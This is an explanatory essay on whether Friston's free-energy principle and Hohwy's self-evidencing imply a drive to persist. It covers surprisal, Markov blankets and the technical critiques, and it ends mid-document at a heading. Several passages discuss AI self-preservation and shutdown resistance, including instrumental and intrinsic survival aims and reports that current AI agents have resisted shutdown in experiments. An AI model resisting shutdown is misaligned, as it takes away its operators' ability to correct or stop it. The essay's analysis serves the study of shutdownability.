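# Self-evidencing and self-preservation: does the free-energy principle imply a drive to persist?

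## What do the free-energy principle and self-evidencing say?

The free-energy principle is a mathematical claim about any system that keeps its identity over time, from a single cell to a person. According to the principle, one can describe such a system as if it acted to stay within the states usual for its kind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the principle about twenty years ago as an account of the brain, and he and many collaborators have since widened it into a general description of self-organising systems. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) also state it informally, writing that anything that exists "is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

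That sounds like a survival instinct, which could be a problem in the artificial agents that engineers design using the principle. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI agents respond to a shutdown request, starts from the premise that stopping when an authorised operator tells them to matters more as agents become more capable. If whatever persists also strives to persist, an agent designed on the principle might have a reason to prevent its operator from shutting it down. This doesn't follow if "striving" is only a way of talking about things that happen to last.

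"Surprise", "evidence" and "self" have technical meanings in this literature, and the survival-instinct reading is appealing partly because of their everyday meanings.

### Surprisal and free energy

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so improbable states and observations have high surprisal. Suppose a healthy person's temperature readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. (This is a simplification, because fevers give real readings a longer upper tail.) Using natural logarithms, a reading of 37 °C then has a surprisal of about 0.2, and a reading of 41 °C has a surprisal of about 32.2. The difference of 32 means that the higher reading is about 80 trillion times less likely than the lower one. As with any continuous quantity, the individual surprisals depend on the scale used, but the difference between them does not.

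Surprisal doesn't depend on whether anyone feels surprised. A nurse who has watched a fever climb all night may fully expect the next reading to be 41 °C, but the surprisal of that reading under the healthy person's distribution is still 32.2.

The distribution in this example covers only observations. A generative model is a probability distribution over both observations and their hidden causes. For a temperature reading $o$, the causes $\theta$ might include infection and heatstroke, and the model combines how likely each cause is beforehand with how likely each reading is given each cause. To get the surprisal of a reading from such a model, one has to add up its probability under every possible combination of causes. That sum quickly becomes too large to compute. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 80 parameters that can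 each take ten values, for which the sum has $10^{80}$ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe.

Variational free energy is a way round the sum. It brings in a guess about the causes, in the form of a distribution $q(\theta)$, and scores the guess and the observation together:

$$F[q] = \underbrace{-\log p(o)}_{\text{surprisal}} + \underbrace{\int q(\theta)\,\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid o)}\,d\theta}_{\text{divergence},\ \ge\, 0}$$

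The second term measures how far the guess lies from $p(\theta\mid o)$, the distribution over causes given by Bayes' rule. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprisal. $F$ is therefore called a bound, and lowering it to some value guarantees that surprisal is no higher than that value. We can compute $F$ even when the surprisal itself is too hard to compute, because the two terms combine into the average, under $q$, of $\log q(\theta) - \log p(o,\theta)$, which requires only the guess and the generative model.

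To see how the bound works in the fever example, suppose that, given a reading of 41 °C, exact reasoning gives a 90% chance of infection and a 10% chance of heatstroke, but the system currently guesses 50% for each. The divergence is then about 0.5, and $F$ is about 32.7. Correcting the guess can only lower $F$ to 32.2. To lower it further, the system has to change the reading itself, for instance by sweating. Once the reading is back at 37 °C, $F$ can fall to 0.2. In the theory, correcting the guess is perception and changing the reading is action. Action accounts for nearly all of the reduction in $F$ here, which is one reason why people so easily move from talking about minimising free energy to talking about staying alive.

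However, this calculation assumes a particular probability distribution. Many birds have a body temperature of about 41 °C, and under a bird's distribution the same formula would favour warming up from 37 °C. "Keep surprisal low" gives no guidance without a distribution that defines which states are probable. Whatever the principle implies about survival has to come from that distribution.

### Blankets and characteristic states

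For a natural system, the principle takes the distribution from how the system behaves over time. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, restrict their account to systems with characteristic states, meaning a set of states that the system comes to occupy wherever it starts. Such a system settles into a probability distribution over states, its steady-state density, which then stays the same. A state with high surprisal is one that systems of this kind are seldom in. The density need only stay constant over the timescale on which the system exists, so the principle describes a system while it lasts.

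A system can keep changing while the probability density over its states stays the same. A heart, for example, moves through its cycle without leaving its characteristic states. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (Albarracin and Sakthivadivel, 2025) describes identity under the free-energy principle as constant self-reconfiguration.

The principle also needs a boundary between a system and its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the system's inside from its outside. Given the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence inwards and do not respond directly to internal states, and active states, which carry influence outwards and do not respond directly to external states. Friston and colleagues illustrate this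 with a single cell, where the surface of the membrane corresponds to the sensory states, the protein filaments just beneath it to the active states, and the contents of the cell to the internal states.

If a system has characteristic states and a blanket, and the derivation's other assumptions hold, its internal and active states tend to move towards lower surprisal. Technical sources state this result cautiously. De Vries writes that such systems behave "as if" they minimise variational free energy, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr write that they can be construed as performing an elementary form of Bayesian inference.

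Many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. Friston and colleagues instead assume that things exist and work out what they must therefore be doing. In *If I Exist, I Have Adapted*, an interview (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), Friston denies that the principle explains an action by its serving survival, and offers instead "If I exist then I have adapted". An ordinary drive such as hunger helps to explain why an animal is still alive next week, whereas the principle takes that survival as its premise and works out how the animal must have been behaving.

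### Where the word "self-evidencing" comes from

The idea of gathering evidence for one's own existence has a separate history in the philosophy of science. In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel called an explanation "self-evidencing" when the event it explains "forms an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for the explanation. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), adapts an illustration from the philosopher Peter Lipton. You look out of the window and see a footprint in the snow. The best explanation is that a burglar has been there, and your evidence for the burglar is the same footprint that the burglar explains.

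The circle is harmless as long as nobody doubts the footprint. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made it, you need independent evidence; you can't appeal to the burglar, because your belief in the burglar rests on the footprint. Hohwy argues that all of a brain's sensory input is like the footprint, since nobody can get outside their own brain to check it. The brain can only keep inferring causes beyond its senses.

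Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, proposed that the brain is self-evidencing in Hempel's sense. The brain's model of the world explains its sensory input, and the input thereby supports the model. The proposal fits the mathematics because statisticians already use "evidence" as a technical term. The evidence for a model is the probability that the model assigns to the data, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lowering surprisal is the same as raising model evidence. De Vries gives the example of a coin that lands heads four times in seven. A model with a strong prior belief in tails has an evidence of about 0.00046, and one with a weaker prior has about 0.0048. The second model's evidence is about ten times higher, but that doesn't mean the model was trying to raise it.

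A brain, unlike a model of a coin, can act to change the data it receives. In Hohwy's example of seeking evidence, someone who suspects a burglar can walk to the window and look for prints. An animal that shivers in the cold goes further and produces the warm reading that its model predicts. Self-evidencing is active in this sense, and this is where it most resembles self-preservation, because the readings that support a warm-blooded animal's model are mostly ones that only a living animal could have.

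But moving from evidence for a model to evidence that an agent exists requires a further assumption. In Friston's 2010 formulation, which Hohwy quotes, keeping surprise low amounts to gathering evidence that the agent exists, provided that "we regard the agent as a model of its world". Without that condition, the result is about model fit, as with the coin. Hohwy defends the condition in his book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), where he identifies the agent with its overall internal model on the ground that an agent which exists must be a self-evidencing model. Readers who reject that identification can accept all the mathematics without accepting that low surprise is evidence of the agent's existence.

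The book states that "self" refers primarily to the circle in which a model explains an observation that then counts as evidence for that same model. For Hohwy, what people ordinarily call their self is only part of the model, the part that represents the causes of our observations that originate within us. A system can therefore be self-evidencing without representing itself, let alone wanting to persist. Hohwy's *Conscious self-evidencing* adds that the basic notion applies to both conscious and non-conscious systems. It also argues that such a system can't look up which states it would survive in, because it would have to know in advance which of indefinitely many possible states it is supposed to occupy. Free energy matters because the system can assess it from the inside.

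### A principle and a theory of agents

The free-energy principle and active inference are easily confused, and the question about machines depends on distinguishing them. The principle is a general description. Friston and colleagues compare it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which no experiment could refute as mathematics, and knowing it doesn't teach anyone how to throw a ball. Whether a given system meets the conditions of the free-energy principle is an empirical question. This literature uses the term "process theories" for claims about the mechanism by which a particular kind of system minimises free energy, such as the claim that the human cortex does it by passing prediction errors between its layers. These are empirical hypotheses and may turn out false.

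Hohwy concludes that because self-evidencing is meant to describe any self-organising thing that exists, it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved it and others did not. A survival instinct, by contrast, is a trait that natural selection can strengthen in one species and weaken in another. So if the free-energy principle does imply a drive to persist, it is an unusual drive, because nothing that persists lacks it.

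Active inference is a theory of how certain agents choose, and also a method for building them. An active inference agent considers possible plans and infers which has the lowest expected free energy. A plan's score is lower the closer its predicted outcomes are to preferred ones and the more the agent expects to learn. Many authors also use "active inference" for whatever the brain does to minimise free energy. De Vries recommends the method for robots that have to work with fluctuating power and late or missing data, and gives the example of a team of football-playing robots. The argument is theoretical and includes no benchmark comparisons.

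Friston, Da Costa and Parr call the free-energy principle "just a theoretical exercise" until someone writes down a generative model and uses it to make a system move. The priors in that model then determine the system's steady state. A cell's characteristic states are the ones in which cells are found, whereas a robot's are initially the ones an engineer specifies, such as a full battery, a ball in the opponents' goal, or both. It is an open question whether the universal claim about persisting things limits what the engineer can choose.

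### Three ways of persisting

A delivery robot may still be running after ten years just because it is well made and well maintained, without having any aim to persist. Its objective may also give some weight to its own continued running. This is intrinsic self-preservation, an aim of continuing to exist that is part of the agent's make-up and does not depend on its other goals. Or its objective may concern only parcels, and it may avoid damage and flat batteries because a broken robot can't deliver them, which is instrumental self-preservation.

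Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives formal versions of the two aims. An agent of the intrinsic type chooses its behaviour to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\Big],$$

that is, the expected number of future moments at which it is alive, with later moments discounted by the factor $\gamma$. An agent of the instrumental type maximises the same kind of sum with a reward $r_t$ in place of the term for being alive. Survival then helps to collect reward without appearing in the formula. From the outside the two can look alike, as Altman stresses, since in most environments both kinds of agent will keep away from the off switch.

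The instrumental kind has the longer history in discussions of AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would often care about it as a means to their final goals. It also cites a dissenting philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who finds that for an agent with randomly selected desires "we should not give better than even odds" to choices that promote its survival. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the shutdown resistance seen in experiments on current AI agents to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct.

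The free-energy principle as it stands fits neither of Altman's formulas, because surprisal includes no term for being alive and no reward. Surprisal depends on a probability distribution over states, and for a living thing that distribution gives almost no probability to the states of a corpse. One can read the distribution as another way of expressing an intrinsic aim to survive, or as recording only that living things of that kind are usually found alive.

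The choice between those readings matters in practice because it bears on shutdownability, which means shutting down when told to, without trying to prevent or cause the instruction. This definition follows one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, as described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley adds that the agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This makes the design problem hard, because a machine that does nothing easily satisfies the other conditions. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the instruction, since an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to invite a shutdown.

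A robot that merely persists doesn't threaten its designers' ability to shut it down. Both kinds of self-preservation can, but the remedies differ. If the robot guards its switch for the sake of the parcels, its designers can work on its goal about parcels. If it values its own running, they can try to leave that value out. But if the mathematics implied that anything that lasts has a drive to continue, they could not leave that drive out of any system durable enough to be useful.

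The first question is what must be true of a system before it tends towards its characteristic states, and how much of that is built into the definition of a thing. The second is whether such a tendency deserves to be called wanting. Philosophers who know the mathematics well disagree about what it can tell us. In May 2026 the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind (ISPSM) held a symposium on whether the principle can help us understand what sort of being we are, with Hohwy's book representing the positive answer and Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* the negative. Organisms that die for their offspring are a test for any view that living things resist leaving their usual states. The questions about machines are narrower and easier to check. They are whether survival appears anywhere in the objective of an active inference agent, whether such an agent would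 resist a shutdown instruction, and what the agents already built have done.

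## How does the mathematics get from persisting to resisting surprise?

The derivation starts from the assumption that a system persists and concludes that it resists surprise. This takes a few lines of standard statistical physics and applies equally to a weight on a spring and a cell. Later steps, which turn resistance to surprise into something like perception and action, need further assumptions, and most of the technical dispute is about those assumptions.

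### From a steady state to a descent on surprisal

The derivation starts with a random dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change under a fixed rule plus noise:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here $x$ lists all the states of a thing and its surroundings. The flow $f(x)$ gives the average direction and speed of movement from $x$, and $\omega$ is the noise. The standard version assumes, for living and nonliving things alike, that $f$ stays the same over time and that the noise is Gaussian, has strength $\Gamma$, and is independent from one moment to the next.

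The next assumption is that the system has a steady-state density $p(x)$. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, motivate it by observing that a living thing keeps its characteristic form, and so prevents its states from dispersing as they would if it came to equilibrium with its surroundings. This is a good reason to study systems with a steady state, but it doesn't show that any particular system has one. Friston, Da Costa and Parr say openly that they stipulate the steady state.

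The derivation is easy to misread because its motivation comes from thermodynamics. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that Friston's early writings often conflate variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy, which is the energy available for physical work such as moving a piston. An animal has to eat to maintain its supply of thermodynamic free energy, and lowering its variational free energy does not by itself provide any. The two can coincide in special cases, and the paper works through one for a population of neurons that outside stimulation keeps away from equilibrium.

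Now comes the step from persisting to resisting. Noise on its own spreads a density out, as a drop of ink spreads in water. If the density nevertheless stays the same, the flow must carry probability back exactly as fast as the noise disperses it. Writing $\mathcal{I}(x) = -\log p(x)$ for surprisal, this balance gives

$$f(x) = \underbrace{-\Gamma\,\nabla \mathcal{I}(x)}_{\text{descent}} + \underbrace{Q\,\nabla \mathcal{I}(x)}_{\text{circulation}}$$

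The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{I}$ points in the direction surprisal rises fastest, so the descent term moves the system towards less surprising states. The circulation term, which contains an antisymmetric matrix $Q$ (one that equals minus its own transpose), moves the system along contours of equal surprisal and leaves the density unchanged. The rewriting adds only one assumption about the system, that $\Gamma$ and $Q$ are the same in every state. If they vary, correction terms appear.

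So a system that stays in a steady state despite noise must already tend towards probable states. Similarly, if the water level in a bath stays constant while the tap is running, water must be leaving the bath.

### A noisy spring

The simplest system with a steady state has a single variable:

$$dx = -kx\,dt + \sqrt{2\Gamma}\,dW$$

This describes a weight on a spring in a thick fluid, where $x$ is the distance from the resting position, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $dW$ stands for random kicks. Take $k = 1$ and $\Gamma = 0.5$. The position of the weight then settles into a Gaussian density with mean 0 and variance $\Gamma/k = 0.5$, and the surprisal is

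$$\mathcal{I}(x) = x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\pi.$$

The gradient of the surprisal is $2x$, so the descent term is $-0.5 \times 2x = -x$, which is the pull of the spring. At $x = 2$ the surprisal is 4 nats higher than at $x = 0$ (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), so the density there is about 55 times lower. From $x = 2$ the weight tends to move back towards 0 only because the spring pulls on it, though one can also describe this as a system that finds itself in a surprising state and corrects it.

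Surprisal plays no part in causing the movement. We needed $k$ and $\Gamma$ to calculate the density, and the density to calculate the surprisal. If we halve the stiffness, the variance doubles and the surprisal at a displacement of 2 is only 2 nats above the minimum. The looser spring has a different density, like the bird with its higher normal temperature, but it isn't worse at avoiding surprise.

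If we reverse the sign of $k$, the force pushes the weight away from the centre. The weight never settles, so there is no steady-state density and the derivation doesn't apply. The principle therefore doesn't predict that systems will return to their usual states, because it only applies to systems that do. De Vries is right that when a system drifts towards improbable states, its dynamics tend to push it back and so maintain the agent's recognisable form, but this is equally true of the spring.

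Even "minimising surprisal" only loosely describes what the weight does. On average, $x^2$ changes at a rate of $1 - 2x^2$, so surprisal tends to fall only when the weight is more than about 0.71 from the centre. Closer in, the kicks raise surprisal faster than the spring lowers it, so a weight at 0, the least surprising position, soon moves somewhere more surprising. In the long run, surprisal averages half a nat above its minimum.

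Circulation requires at least two variables. If we add a second spring of the same kind, with position $y$, and then add $3y$ to the flow of $x$ and $-3x$ to the flow of $y$, the pair spirals around the centre instead of heading straight for it. The added terms don't change the pair's density. A beating heart goes through its cycle in the same way.

### Adding a boundary and beliefs

So far $x$ has included the surroundings. To get a thing that resists surprising sensations, the derivation divides the states into external states $\eta$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\mu$. It then makes two assumptions that are easy to run together:

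- **Sparse coupling**, which is about causes. External states don't act directly on internal or active states, and internal states don't act directly on external or sensory ones.
- **The Markov blanket**, which is about statistics. In the steady-state density, internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active states.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr also need there to be no circulating flow between the active and internal states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. If all of this holds, the formula for the flow splits up, and the part for the active and internal states, written together as $\alpha$, becomes

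$$f_\alpha(\mu, b) = (Q_{\alpha\alpha} - \Gamma_{\alpha\alpha})\,\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{I}(\mu, b),$$

where $b$ stands for the blanket states. This is a derived result. The active and internal states tend to move down the slope of the surprisal of the thing's own states, and the external states no longer appear in the equation. It is the noisy spring again, with a boundary around it.

The last step introduces beliefs. Each blanket state has an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states always have different average internal states, then each average internal state corresponds to one distribution over external states. The theory defines the system's "belief" as that distribution. The divergence term in the free energy is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprisal, and descending the gradient of one also descends the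 gradient of the other. This step assumes only that the mapping from average internal states to distributions exists.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr illustrate this with a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, its volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Once we know the volume, knowing the air temperature doesn't help us predict the height. Each expected height corresponds to a distribution of air temperatures, so we can describe the thermometer as inferring the temperature or as a tube of expanding metal. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that "as if" stands for a mathematical equivalence that can be interpreted in several ways. The equivalence doesn't settle whether any of these interpretations amounts to a drive.

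### How often the conditions hold

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined Friston's 2013 version of the derivation and proved that sparse coupling and a Markov blanket don't imply each other. Their counterexamples are linear systems, in effect networks of noisy springs. Sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket because influences travel around loops. Something outside affects the boundary, the boundary affects the inside, and both sides keep traces of this after the boundary's state has changed. Inside and outside can therefore remain correlated even when the boundary's present state is known.

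One can try to remove these correlations by ruling out circulating flow between the groups of states. Biehl and colleagues showed that under a strict version of this rule, sensory states can no longer act directly on internal states, and active states can no longer act directly on external ones. The groups then form a chain in which sensory information reaches internal states only through active states, so it is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are the right names.

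The 2013 paper also claimed that internal states encode beliefs about the outside in such a way that the system's motion descends free energy. Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample to this claim, taken at face value. They added that even where the equations hold, they require only that the gap between the system's beliefs and the correct ones has no slope, so a constant error would satisfy them as well as no error.

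In their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr wrote that some of these observations are correct but that none undermines the principle. They conceded that sparse coupling and blankets are independent, restricted the principle to systems with both, and specified a form of flow that guarantees both. The chain is a special case of this form, which they think may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell. On beliefs, they answered that the size of a constant error doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every height on a hill doesn't change its slope. But they accepted that nothing guarantees the error is constant. On their account, the principle is that one can always read self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and only on average, not that self-organisation minimises variational free energy.

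This reply defends the theorem by narrowing it, so it matters how many systems the theorem still covers. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest ones that can interact with their surroundings and stay out of equilibrium. They found that these systems meet the requirements only in a very narrow range of parameters.

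These systems violate the blanket requirement only slightly. If every state decays at a rate of 1 and the couplings between states have a strength of 0.1, then by their formula a boundary state that acts on both the inside and the outside creates a direct dependence of about 0.0025 between them, on a scale where each state's own term is 1. Approximate blankets are therefore easy to get, although an exact one needs special wiring or a chance cancellation.

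The requirement about circulating flow is much harder to meet, because the terms that should vanish grow in direct proportion to the couplings. To remove them, Aguilera and colleagues had to cut the direct links from active to external states and from sensory to internal states. They also had to make every remaining link between groups symmetrical, so that each group affects its neighbour exactly as the neighbour affects it. Organisms don't generally interact with their environments this way. A cell pumps some substances in and others out, and this asymmetry helps it stay different from its surroundings.

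Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem that remains even when all the requirements hold. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) contains a lemma that the flow of some states, averaged over all the others, follows the slope of those states' own surprisal. But showing that a system tracks its environment requires knowing how the best estimate of the outside changes as the boundary changes, and the average of a rate of change generally differs from the rate of change of an average. In a simulation with random couplings of ±0.1, the estimate that followed the average flow drifted like a random walk, while the true estimate did not. The two also diverged when the noise was a hundred times weaker.

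Aguilera and colleagues compare the situation to natural selection. Organisms may maximise their fitness on average, but that tells us very little about what a given organism will do next. I think the comparison would rule out any quick inference from the mathematics to a survival drive, because a drive has to operate in the individual.

Three replies appeared in 2022. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa derived the exact conditions under which sparse coupling produces a blanket when the steady-state density is Gaussian, but left it to future work to check whether realistic models meet them. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about the flow of a system's most likely state, but argued that the critics had misread how the minima of surprisal and free energy relate. *On Bayesian Mechanics*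 grants that the principle applies only vacuously to linear systems of this sort, and conjectures that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large, sparsely coupled ones. If so, a brain could have a blanket even if a handful of coupled springs does not, but the conjecture does not address the step from average flow to individual behaviour.

More recent work studies more lifelike systems. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) simulates two chemicals that react, diffuse and form dividing spots, and tests whether a boundary based on chemical flux statistically separates the inside of a spot from the outside. Even if it does, interpreting a spot's internal states as beliefs also requires a smooth map between expected internal and external states, and a steady-state density over the whole configuration, which here has about two million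 variables. The paper also discusses the complaint that if researchers may choose the blanket afterwards, they can redescribe almost any dynamics as inference. Basing the boundary on chemical flux is one way to address this.

None of these objections affects agents that engineers design to minimise expected free energy, as Biehl and colleagues themselves point out. They dispute the claim that such agents emerge unaided from a random process.

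### Systems that die

A more basic difficulty with applying the derivation to living things is that they die and stay dead. Suppose the noisy spring breaks permanently if the weight ever reaches a distance of 2 from the centre in either direction. If the weight starts at the centre, the spring lasts about 27 units of time on average, where one unit is roughly the time the spring needs to pull the weight two thirds of the way back. After 270 units, the chance that the spring is still intact is less than 1 in 20,000.

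The only density that never changes puts all its weight on "broken". Under that density, a broken spring has zero surprisal and an intact one has infinite surprisal. The same is true of anything with a constant risk of irreversible death, however small. If we applied the principle to the true long-run density of a mortal organism, the organism's characteristic state would be death, and staying alive would be surprising.

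The obvious remedy is to use the density of the survivors. The positions of springs that haven't yet broken settle into a stable distribution. Friston and his co-authors in effect allow for this by requiring only that the density stay constant for as long as the system exists. If systems usually last much longer than they take to settle, the approximation is good for most purposes.

The mismatch, however, is worst near the breaking point. The survivors' density falls to zero there, so surprisal rises without limit. If the weight descended that surprisal, the force pushing it back would keep growing as it approached the breaking point. In fact, the spring's pull just short of that point is about 2, the same as before we made the breaking point lethal.

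Someone who studied only springs that had lasted a very long time could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weight avoids the edge. In their records, the weight turns back from the edge more sharply than the spring's pull can explain, because a record ended whenever the weight failed to turn back. Organisms, unlike the spring, often do have mechanisms for avoiding danger, but we have to find them by studying the organism, since the statistics of survivors can look like avoidance even where there is none.

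### Probabilities of whole paths

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, drop the steady state altogether. They assign probabilities to paths, meaning the ways in which the states might develop over a limited interval, and assume only that the flow doesn't change during that interval. The surprisal of a path then measures how much noise it takes to produce it. For the noisy spring it is, apart from a constant,

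$$A = \int \frac{(\dot{x} + kx)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt = \frac{1}{2}\int (\dot{x} + x)^2\,dt,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity of the weight. The most likely path, known as the path of least action, is the one on which the noise contributes nothing. From $x = 2$ it leads to about 0.74 after one unit of time. A path on which lucky kicks keep the weight at 2 for the whole unit has a surprisal 2 nats higher.

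This version can describe mortal systems because it includes no claim about the long run, but it no longer connects resisting surprise with persisting. The spring with its sign reversed, which the steady-state version had to exclude, has a path of least action on which the weight runs away, from 2 to about 5.4 in one unit of time. Staying put would again be 2 nats more surprising. If a cell's membrane has ruptured and its most likely future is to fall apart, then falling apart is its least surprising path. Friston and colleagues say that one can interpret paths of least action as a system's "preferred trajectories", but a trajectory can be "preferred" in this sense and end in the system's destruction.

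The path version solves one of the problems with blankets. If no flow depends on both internal and external states, and the noise in different states is independent, then the history of the inside is independent of the history of the outside given the history of the boundary. Sparse coupling is now enough, so the derivation doesn't have to assume a blanket separately. But one has to know the boundary's whole path over the interval, whereas the older version needed only its present state. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which links the principle to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, also defines independence in terms of blanket paths.

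The step about beliefs still needs a suitable mapping from the boundary to the inside. For nonlinear systems, Friston and colleagues offer a plausibility argument that many systems should have one, because many maps between spaces of paths have the required property. They also ask whether minimising free energy explains or merely describes what happens inside a system. They answer that nobody can observe internal states except through the blanket, so one can only say that the system looks as if it is inferring something.

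Friston and colleagues restrict the theory further to get from beliefs to purposeful action, considering only things whose own states have negligible noise. They suggest that this may include all large objects, because random fluctuations average out. For such a thing, the surprisal of a course of action equals the expected surprisal of the resulting sensations minus the expected information gain. These are the two parts of expected free energy. Friston and colleagues interpret sensations with low surprisal as the ones the thing prefers, so it looks as if it seeks them out while learning about their causes.

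A system without noise follows its path of least action whatever that path is, although this description makes it sound much more like an agent with aims. The "cost" comes from the probabilities of the sensations that the system in fact has, so survival has a low cost only if the system's dynamics already make survival likely. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that, to an observer, is searching for food. In their description, the fish merely believes that the water carries it along in a way that happens to deliver food to its mouth, and its movements make that belief come true.

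## Is resisting surprise the same as wanting to persist?

The derivation of the free-energy principle supports the claim that if a system persists, it looks as if it minimises surprisal. In 2012 Friston put the idea more strongly as "one simple imperative; avoid surprises and you will last longer", which reads like advice to something that wants to last. People who see a survival drive in the principle also go further than the derivation, concluding that the system minimises surprisal in order to persist.

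Companies illustrate the difference between the two claims. Any company that has traded for a hundred years has stayed solvent throughout, and we know this without opening its accounts. But this doesn't tell us whether the company will survive next year, or whether its directors ever cared about its survival rather than about each year's profits. The free-energy principle also starts from systems that have persisted, and it applies to the noisy spring, which doesn't care about anything.

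By minimising surprisal, a system stays typical of its kind, which is not quite the same as continuing to exist. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, describe a system as non-existent once it occupies states uncharacteristic of its kind, giving the example of a fish out of water. But a fish on the deck of a boat still exists in the ordinary sense, and is alive, at least for a few minutes. Staying typical usually keeps an animal alive, but an animal in danger may have to do something very untypical to survive.

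### What "as if" permits

Friston explained his use of "as if" in a reply to *The Idealized Mind*, a 2025 book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff. Kirchhoff argues that the brain performs probabilistic inference only under an idealisation. Friston replies that some idealisations lose no accuracy at the right scale. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity and still describe its movement exactly, although someone planning a landing also needs to know about the craters. Friston thinks that describing the activity of populations of neurons as inference about the causes of sensations can be exact in the same way.

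He concludes that the equivalence "licences a teleological or functionalist interpretation" of the brain, meaning one in terms of purposes or functions. The equivalence allows this interpretation but doesn't require it, so someone who describes the same neurons only by their voltages and chemistry makes no mathematical mistake.

The equivalence also holds for the mercury thermometer that Friston and his co-authors use as an illustration, so it can't by itself give a brain purposes without giving them to the thermometer too. If talk of purposes suits brains better than thermometers, some further fact about brains must explain why. Nave looks for that fact in living bodies' need to keep rebuilding themselves, and Hohwy looks for it in what it takes to make a mistake.

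### Does existing bring a standard with it?

Hohwy starts from an old puzzle about error. Suppose an animal enters a certain internal state whenever it meets a dog, and one day it enters the same state when it meets a sheep. We want to say that it mistook the sheep for a dog, but its past behaviour also fits the interpretation that the state meant "dog or sheep" all along. A teacher who supplies correct labels doesn't solve the problem, because the animal has to interpret the labels too. Wiring the right responses into the animal doesn't solve it either, because the wiring determines only what the animal will do, not what it should do.

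His solution is that existing already involves a standard of correctness. For a self-organising system, on his analysis, to exist is to keep to a limited range of states, and so to minimise surprisal. The system does this by minimising free energy, which brings its guess about the causes of its sensations closer to the one given by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is a clear example of a norm, because it prescribes how much weight to give to evidence and to prior belief. The physical process that keeps the system going therefore also approximates a norm.

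The system can still fall short, because free energy has to fall only on average. In the earlier fever example, the system that gave infection and heatstroke equal chances did about 0.5 nats worse than it should have. This shortfall doesn't depend on what any outsider wants from the system. A slow clock is bad only because people want to know the time, but on Hohwy's account an animal can do better or worse at being what it is. This is the most promising route from the mathematics to something like an aim, since anything with an aim can also succeed or fail at it.

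But a system can be judged by a standard that doesn't drive its behaviour. Hohwy rejects the "in order to" reading, on which systems minimise surprise to achieve a known goal of continued existence. He holds that following the "rule" of minimising free energy is equivalent to existing, which makes it an odd candidate for an aim. A student who neglects the aim of passing an exam may fail, but will still exist afterwards. A system that gave up minimising free energy for good would, by Hohwy's analysis, no longer exist, so it can't treat this as one goal to weigh against others. On his account, the system's physical make-up drives its behaviour.

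Sometimes the standard is physically built into the system. When body temperature rises too far, the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates it, triggers sweating, so the deviation itself causes the correction. If the cortex works by passing prediction errors between its layers, then errors in its predictions also cause it to change. But these are empirical claims about particular mechanisms that respond to temperatures and errors. An animal may have hundreds of such mechanisms without having one that responds to the prospect of no longer existing.

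Another difficulty is that the norm concerns inference. An animal that correctly infers that it is freezing to death fully meets Bayes' standard. Its sensations have high surprisal, but its beliefs contain no mistake. To call this a failure that the animal should correct, we have to add that it ought to be warm, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy treats reducing uncertainty as the fundamental outcome of action and argues that utility emerges from it. He also asks whether self-evidencing makes agents inherently egotistical, and answers that value and ethics can't arise from self-evidencing alone. On this view, one would have to derive a wish to go on living from the reduction of uncertainty together with facts about the particular agent.

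### Whose model is it?

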